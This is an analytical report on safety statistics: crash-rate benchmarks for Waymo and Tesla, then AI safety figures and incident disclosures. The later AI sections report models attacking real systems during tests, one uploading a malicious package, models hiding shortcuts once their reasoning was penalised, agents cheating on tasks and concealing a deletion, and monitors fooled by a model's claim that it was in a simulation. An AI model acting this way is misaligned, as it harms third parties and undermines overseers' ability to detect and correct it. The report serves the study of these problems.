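They then adjust the human crash rate for where in each county the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. If robotaxis do 60% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.4, the rate human drivers would have with that mix of streets.

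The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. Comparing Waymo's figure with the crash rate would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Police records omit vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car didn't hit anything and wasn't hit. This keeps the comparison even, but if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the robotaxi's part in the crash is missing from both sides.

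Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national, and reporting may differ in Waymo's cities, but even a large error would leave most of the gap. The benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to eliminate it. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

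Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo still cannot adjust for the time of day. Its cars also have no driver who could be hurt and sometimes travel empty, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no safer. The airbag results are a useful check on this because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82%.

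The results for separate cities are more puzzling:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human benchmark for injury crashes is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, yet Waymo's own rate is lower in San Francisco. Perhaps the cars avoid most of the crashes that make some cities more dangerous for human drivers. Police in different cities may also record minor injuries differently, which would make some benchmarks too high or too low. Waymo's rate is still far below the benchmark in every city, but the narrow statistical margins understate the uncertainty in the size of the reduction.

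### Independent support and open disputes

Waymo's researchers published the benchmark method and two comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The latest figures use the same methods but come from an update to Waymo's own web page. Waymo publishes the underlying crash list and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

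Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police records. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

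The later study also compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people, because Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road. The reductions were 86% in property-damage claims and 90% in bodily-injury claims. These figures imply that the recent models had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average car, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of their advantage.

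The insurance data cover liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes for which someone else had to pay. The studies are also not fully independent of Waymo, since three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers.

Jang compared the mix of crash types for self-driving cars with that for human drivers, using induced exposure instead of mileage. The results for junction and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's. However, like a reporting odds ratio, this comparison supports only the pattern of crash types, not the overall reduction in crashes. Jang's data also come from reports that the operators wrote.

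Other critics dispute what Waymo should be compared with and what it should count. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is reasonable for estimating the effect on today's roads but does not show whether Waymo drives better than a sober professional. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers cover a wide enough range of crashes. But in 2024, Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, which is closer to the choice a passenger faces.

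Crash rates also omit other kinds of harm. Waymo's tables do not count, for example, the delay to an ambulance blocked by a stationary robotaxi. In a letter of 16 June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal list stalled vehicles that block emergency services, traffic violations and sudden stops. They cite a news report that five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting.

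Waymo's argument about total harm is weaker than its evidence about crash rates. The company says it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total traffic by more than 80%. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk removes no human driving, so it adds some risk of a crash, however low Waymo's crash rate is. The net effect depends on how many of Waymo's miles replace miles people would have driven.

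### How many miles each severity needs

Rare crashes take far more miles to measure. The required distance is:

**miles needed = number of crashes expected at the human rate / human crash rate per mile**

If human drivers would have had three crashes of a given type over the distance a new system has driven, a system that crashes as often as they do would still have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. A record with no crashes is therefore meaningful evidence that the system is safer only if human drivers would have had at least roughly three over the same distance.

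If a self-driving system has half the crash rate of human drivers, an analyst has about an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower once it has driven the distance in which human drivers would have about 25 crashes. The human crash rates in the first three rows below come from Waymo's benchmarks. The last row assumes one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the US rate of road deaths.

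| Type of crash | Miles needed with a perfect record | Miles needed if the system halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.8 million | 6.6 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.9 million | 16 million |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 119 million |
| Death | 300 million | 2.5 billion |

Waymo's 271 million miles are more than enough to assess the first three types of crash, but would be too few to assess deaths even if its cars had never been in a fatal crash. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet judge deaths separately and includes them in the serious-injury category. A company with two million miles could draw conclusions about injuries only if its record were close to perfect.

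The same arithmetic limits what crash data can show about a new software version. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month, and at that pace it takes seven months to drive 119 million miles. Its crash figures also combine all software versions. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the cumulative rate would barely change at first, because most of the miles would come from older versions. Waymo therefore judges new versions by tests before release and uses the crash record as a later check.

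### Tesla's claims and method

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash record therefore reflects how the software and the driver perform together.

According to the senators, Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In November 2025 Tesla published a safety report claiming seven times fewer major collisions and seven times fewer minor ones. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, examined that report. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, cites these figures for major collisions on highways:

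| | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 8.9 million | 0.11 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 5 million | 0.20 |
| US average | 1.5 million | 0.67 |

A Tesla with FSD on travels 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average US car. But a manually driven Tesla travels 3.3 times as far as the average car, so a Tesla goes only 1.8 times as far with FSD on as it does when driven manually. Koopman argues that 1.8 is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to use FSD, and that even this comparison is unreliable.

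Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is more direct, and says the US average merely reinforces it. To calculate that average, it divided all US vehicle miles by an official estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away.

The official data do not divide crashes into highway and other roads in the way Tesla does. Tesla therefore took the proportions from its own manually driven cars and applied them to the national rate. It estimated minor collisions in the same way:

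**US minor rate = US major rate × (Tesla minor rate / Tesla major rate)**

Tesla calculates its "US average" for minor collisions from its estimate of the US major collision rate, rather than by measuring minor collisions. Its US figures for highways and other roads depend on the same estimate, so if that estimate is twice the true rate, all three figures are also twice as high as they should be. The large advantages over the US average are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

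### Where Tesla's comparison breaks down

Tesla and the US average count different crashes. Tesla identifies a major collision mostly by whether an airbag or a similar single-use safety device deployed in its own car. The US average counts every vehicle in a tow-away crash, including vehicles that were not towed and had no airbag deployment. The senators say Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments.

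Tesla says it uses tow-away crashes because they come closest in severity to its own definition. One alternative source covers all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which involve only property damage, and another covers only deaths. This is a fair reason to prefer the tow-away data to those two, but the tow-away definition still differs from Tesla's.

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers had 1.61 crashes per million miles in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, but only 1.06 in which their own did. If the same proportion applied on highways, counting only each car's own airbags would reduce Tesla's factor of 5.9 to about 3.9. Leaving out tow-away crashes in which no airbag deployed would reduce it further.

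The US average also has an error in the other direction. As Tesla points out, it omits crashes not reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer. Crashes in which a car has to be towed probably go unreported less often, so this error is unlikely to cancel the mismatch.

As Tesla acknowledges, the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that are standard on new ones. Age may explain only part of the 3.3-fold gap between manually driven Teslas and the average car, because in the insurance study of Waymo, recent models had only 14% to 20% fewer liability claims than the average car. Liability claims are not the same as major collisions, but mismatched definitions, and who drives Teslas and where, probably explain more of the gap than age does.

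Drivers often take over just before a crash, so an analyst has to decide how long after the system is switched off a crash should still be attributed to it. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before it, which it says accounts for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, to allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. Koopman says drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger.

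The choice of time window can affect both sides of a comparison within Tesla's fleet, because a crash that is not attributed to FSD may be attributed to manual driving instead. Suppose FSD has 100 major collisions in 890 million miles and manual driving has 200 in a billion, so the manual rate is 1.8 times the FSD rate. If 20 of the 200 happened between five and 30 seconds after the driver switched FSD off, a 30-second window would count them as FSD collisions. The totals would then be 120 for FSD and 180 for manual driving, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. Reclassifying 41 collisions would lower the ratio to about 1.0, eliminating FSD's advantage.

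A 30-second window also includes crashes unrelated to FSD, such as one in which a driver leaves the highway, switches the system off and then misjudges a turn. Tesla could settle much of this dispute by publishing its results for both windows.

Tesla's cars send crash data automatically over a mobile connection, but Tesla says that poor reception or damage to the car's communication systems can prevent this. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. The most violent crashes may therefore be the least likely to be recorded. This would not distort a comparison between Tesla crashes with FSD on and off if both kinds lost data equally often. The error remains in the comparison with the US average, because police can record a crash however badly the car is damaged.

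Drivers choose when to use FSD, and Koopman cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Manual driving then includes more of the difficult miles. This problem affects even the comparison that Tesla considers most direct, and Tesla corrects only part of it by separating highways from other roads.

One of Koopman's own comparisons is weak. He notes that Tesla's US crash rate is three times as high off highways as on them, whereas federal data show a death rate almost twice as high on rural roads as on urban ones. He treats this as a large discrepancy, but the two ratios need not agree, because rural roads are not the same as highways and deaths are not the same as crashes.

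Koopman concludes that a fair test might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving without it. That seems right. The known errors mostly favour Tesla, so the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer are unsupported, but the errors do not show that FSD is unsafe.

### One crash per 57,000 miles

A much-quoted early figure for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin is about one crash per 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. The national rate of police-reported crashed vehicles is 3.3 per million miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash more than five times as often as human drivers.

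This comparison is also weak, because the robotaxi figure includes minor contacts that drivers would seldom report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported. If that applied to every human crash, the national rate would rise to about 8.2, and the robotaxis' rate would be only about twice as high. Light contacts could account for much of the remaining gap. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Removing the same share from Tesla's count would lower its rate to about 10.

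Other differences remain even then. Austin's streets are busier than the average US road, which makes the robotaxis look worse than they are. In the early months, a Tesla employee rode in the car and could intervene, which makes the software look better. The fleet is also small and has had few crashes, so the figure could change a lot by chance. The figure is a reason to ask Tesla for fuller data, but it does not establish a fivefold risk.

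### The Standing General Order

Much of the US crash data behind these disputes comes from one federal rule. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, or advanced driver assistance, such as FSD. The system must have been active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current requirements:

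| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | Not required |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | Not required |

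NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,700 for driver assistance. These totals cannot show which technology is safer, because the two have different reporting thresholds and NHTSA's reporting order does not require mileage data.

Several commenters on the order asked NHTSA to collect mileage. NHTSA replied that the order is "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work, and that the agency can request mileage when it investigates.

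A count of crashes can help regulators decide what to investigate, even without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company testing automated cars in Texas, after reviewing its crash reports and video footage. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the crashes involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles or responding to objects that partly blocked the lane.

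The senators reply that companies are already using safety statistics to promote their cars, and that the regulator, NHTSA, lacks the data to check those statistics. They want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet size and road type, as well as the methods behind public safety claims. They also object that Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. Nobody outside the company and the regulator can check how Tesla classified a crash without those details.

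Changes to the order also affect trends. An amended version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to a supporting document from NHTSA. It no longer requires companies to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the exemptions and said the new version did not properly address underreporting. Comparisons across that date should use only crash types that companies had to report under both versions.

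The change may also mean that Waymo's injury figures miss a few crashes. Waymo says that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. But as NHTSA describes the rules, a company may no longer have to report a crash in which someone hits a stationary robotaxi, causes little damage and complains of a sore neck, unless that person goes to hospital. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, and they are probably too rare to change the overall result much.

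NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned rule on how to assess automated driving, including measures to track safety outcomes. Two bills in Congress would add exposure data. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order with a national database and require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It was still a bill in mid-2026. The AV Safety Data Act would require companies to report mileage and unplanned stops, according to Senator Markey's office.

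Anyone could use quarterly totals to calculate a crash rate for each company, but a benchmark like Waymo's also requires mileage by location and type of road.

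## Safety figures published for AI models

AI developers and the firms that test their models have no shared unit like the mile in road-safety research. They publish rates per question, per test run, per conversation and per transcript, and sometimes give different rates the same name. A reader can compare two of these figures only after finding out what each publisher counted, out of what total, and how it detected the cases.

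### Rates that leave out the successes

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026 it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. That sounds as though 59% of the model's answers were false, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate differently:

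**hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly, so the total number of wrong answers also depends on how often it fails. With a rate of 59%, a model that gets 90% of questions right gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions, and a model that gets half right gives wrong answers to 29.5%.

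The model with the higher rate can therefore make fewer errors. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions and give no partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong | 60 | 150 |
| Not attempted | 40 | 350 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |
| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | 6% | 23% |

Model A has twice Model B's hallucination rate but gives 60% fewer wrong answers. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the figure in the last row. The hallucination rate is useful for the narrower question of how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

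In the published results, Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, had both the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate was roughly 57%, or 12 points out of 21. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

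In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. It warns that most models score lower as a result, even though they have not got worse. Removing easy questions hardly affects the hallucination rate. If the firm removes 400 of the questions that model A answered correctly, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 83% and its wrong answers rise from 6% to 10% of the total, but its hallucination rate stays at 60%.

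OpenAI publishes its own "hallucination rate". Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's listed rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. The changes raised the ratio of the older model's rate to the newer one's from 2.9 to 4.7, although neither model had changed. OpenAI's 2% and the 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra come from different tests, so the gap between them does not mean the model got worse.

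### When the method of detection changes

A developer can also accidentally change the probability that its models' incidents are recorded. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

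Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have reported a 61% improvement. If the second figure is a share of all the shortcuts the model took, the visible share fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. With exposure unchanged, the formula for comparing two periods gives:

r₂ / r₁ = 0.39 ÷ (0.636 / 0.888) ≈ 0.54

The model then took about 46% fewer shortcuts in total, but 77% more that it did not mention. If the figure is instead a share of all tasks, unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled, and the total rose unless the model had initially taken shortcuts openly in more than 41% of tasks. Either way, the 61% exaggerates the improvement. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

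A more sensitive monitor can raise the count of recorded incidents, as new police software did for serious injuries in Britain. Unlike police forces, AI developers can correct for this by running the new monitor over old transcripts and comparing both periods by the same method.

### What "no incidents found" can establish

Suppose an evaluator examines n randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of a particular failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

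(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

**upper limit ≈ 3 / n**

Finding no cases in one million conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to three per million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the threshold of three expected crashes for self-driving cars comes from the same calculation.

That limit assumes that the evaluator catches every case. If the method catches only a share s of them, the chance that a given conversation produces a detected case is p × s, and the limit becomes:

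**upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × s)**

If a method catches only a fifth of cases, the true rate could therefore be as high as 15 per million. On a service with a billion conversations a month, that could mean as many as 15,000 cases, even though the evaluator truthfully reported finding none.

Evaluators can estimate s by planting known cases among the conversations. If the method catches four out of 20, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%. At 6%, the upper limit is about 50 per million. Planted cases resemble known failures, so the method may catch a smaller share of unfamiliar ones.

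Anthropic's searches for security incidents show how hard it is to establish that none occurred. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were taking security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

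Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

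The tiny rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts has little practical meaning, because the larger search deliberately included many kinds of transcript unrelated to security tests, and these dilute the rate. The numerator also depends on whether one counts incidents or runs. One of the four incidents consisted of four runs against the same target, so there were seven runs in all.

The second search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it was sensitive. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, and it would miss a fifth more often than not. These four were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

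The worst cases may be harder to detect than the average one. In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The company later tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

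A company can also have no known incidents because it has not looked for any. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In June, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incidents, although at least two had already happened.

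### Rates from real use

Anthropic pays people to converse with its models and rate their responses. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that are meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports from the company's August risk report, about 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording suspicious traffic. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the participants had typed:

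| Stage of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| Exchanges | about 133 million |
| Transcripts flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Of these, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output | 378 |
| Remaining transcripts | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations had both legitimate and potentially harmful uses.

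If Sonnet 5 missed nothing, finding no cases in 133 million exchanges gives an upper limit of about one in 44 million exchanges. But an exchange is a poor unit for this risk, because a single determined person could cause a disaster and could spread the work over many harmless-looking conversations. The upper limit per person, for a similar workforce, is three in 50,000, or about one in 17,000. If the review would have caught only a fifth of such people, the limit rises to about one in 3,300.

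The red-teaming transcripts need their own upper limit. Staff read 30 of the 378 and found no real misuse, so by the rule of three up to 10% of them, or about 38, could contain it. Anthropic acknowledges that one of its suppliers could probably have hired someone with bad intentions, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. That person's conversations would be among these transcripts, most of which staff did not read. The transcripts could also help measure how well the review worked, since testers know which of their conversations sought harmful content and could count how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

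Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. The report rated the risk as "very low" and did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has since changed that rating to "low". Because nobody was checking the conversations, s was close to zero, and with s that small the formula gives no useful upper limit, however many conversations take place without a reported problem.

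Figures from tests usually have a clearer denominator than figures from real use, such as OpenAI's 65% fall in poor responses about self-harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

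The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. It applies to a model working on a hacking exercise with its safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. The test result cannot confirm or refute that belief. Doing so would require searching ordinary conversations with a method of known sensitivity.

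### METR's review of a "low" risk

The August report also rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low" in mid-July 2026, up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty after the security incidents.

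The "low" rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a judgement, with no numerator or denominator. The report supports it with a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The last claim is partly an argument from absence, because it relies on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones.

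Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

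A reader can consistently accept the verdict and reject the evidence for it. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether or not its aims are safe, so the record is weak evidence about its aims. Reassurance based on a model's inability to cause a catastrophe also stops holding as models become more capable.

More testing would not necessarily help. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, s is zero for those tests, and running ten times as many of them would not lower the upper limit.

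Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its evidence without examining the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for a later project on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that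 could help other developers move faster. METR's judgement was better informed than in its first review, but readers can check less of it for themselves.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. A statement such as "no cases in one million randomly sampled conversations, using a method that caught 40 of 50 planted cases" would be a modest step towards such a claim. It would cover only failures similar to the planted ones, but another evaluator could repeat the work to check the result.

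### What the disclosures do well

Anthropic's account of its security incidents contains most of what a critic needs. In it, the company reports how many transcripts it searched and how many it flagged, admits that its first search missed some, and says which monitors would have failed. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

Anthropic also corrected its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Anthropic had first put most of the blame on the faulty test environment, and it now also blames the models' recklessness,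 which correcting the configuration would not remove.

Google's disclosure is similarly valuable because it lets other developers check whether their own training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Without it, they might take this mistake for progress.

Companies that publish such details can look worse in public counts. The OECD's incident monitor includes an entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), for the August risk report itself. A developer that had the same problems but never searched for them would have no such entry, so it would look safer in a ranking by number of entries despite knowing less about its own models.

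## Which comparisons between deployments are valid

A deployment is an AI system in use with a particular set of users, tasks, permissions and safeguards. Two deployments can have different incident rates because the systems differ or because any of these other factors do. A comparison shows which system is safer only if it holds the other factors constant or adjusts for them, and if both deployments record incidents equally well.

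From strongest to weakest, the main comparisons are:

1. random assignment of users or tasks to systems
2. the same tasks given to each system
3. one deployment before and after a change
4. one system at several sites
5. rates that different companies report themselves
6. raw counts of incidents by company

This order is a rule of thumb, since a careful before-and-after study can be better than a badly run experiment.

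### How a total can reverse the ranking

The mix of tasks alone can make the safer of two systems look worse, as in this invented example:

| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Hard tasks | 10 | 12 |
| All tasks | 9.1 | 3.0 |

Deployment A is safer than deployment B on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is three times B's because 90% of A's tasks are hard, compared with 10% of B's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

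Standardisation corrects for it by applying both systems' rates to the same mix of tasks. If w is the share of easy tasks in that mix:

**standardised rate = w × rate on easy tasks + (1 − w) × rate on hard tasks**

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A's rate is 5.5 and B's is 7.0, so A has 21% fewer incidents. This advantage depends on the mix of tasks, and is 17% with A's own mix (9.1 against 11.0) and 37% with B's (1.9 against 3.0). A customer choosing between the systems should use the mix they expect to have. If A were better on easy tasks and B on hard ones, which system had the lower overall rate would depend on the mix, so companies should publish separate rates for easy and hard tasks along with any total.

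Standardisation adjusts only for what somebody recorded. Staff also have to label tasks as easy or hard before they know the outcome. If they tend to call a task hard because it went wrong, the easy tasks will look safer than they were.

### Random assignment

A company that assigns users to systems at random does not have to measure task difficulty to compare the systems. With enough users, both systems receive about the same mix of easy and hard tasks, and of careful and careless people. The analyst should count users in the group they started in, even if they later switch. Otherwise, people who leave system A after a bad experience would take their difficult work to system B and make B look worse.

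Rare incidents require large experiments. If one system causes one incident per 1,000 tasks and the other causes two, the company needs about 23,500 tasks per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more tasks if each user contributes many similar ones.

Random assignment balances users and tasks, but not the recording probability q, because q can depend on the system. An agent that hides its mistakes will have fewer recorded incidents than an equally unsafe one that admits them. The company therefore has to look for incidents the same way for both systems, without relying on what the agents report.

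### The same tasks for every system

Outside evaluators can rarely assign real users to systems, but they can give every system the same tasks. They also have to match the instructions, tools, permissions, time limits and scoring. OpenAI lists other problems evaluators should check for, including refusals that hide the behaviour under test, tasks a model has seen in training, and impossible tasks.

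Instructions can matter as much as the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Stricter prompts against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A ranking of models under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

The scoring method can also favour some models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to monitor its evaluations for cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Such a monitor may miss more cheating by models that do not explain their plans, which would make those models look more honest than they are.

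### Gray Swan's cheating test

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on the same ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model is tested in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and each variant is run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

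OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. That gap is too large to plausibly be chance, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just above that interval. Because all the models ran the same scenarios, an analyst can compare two models scenario by scenario. This removes the variation caused by some scenarios being more tempting than others, so it can show a difference between two models even when their intervals overlap.

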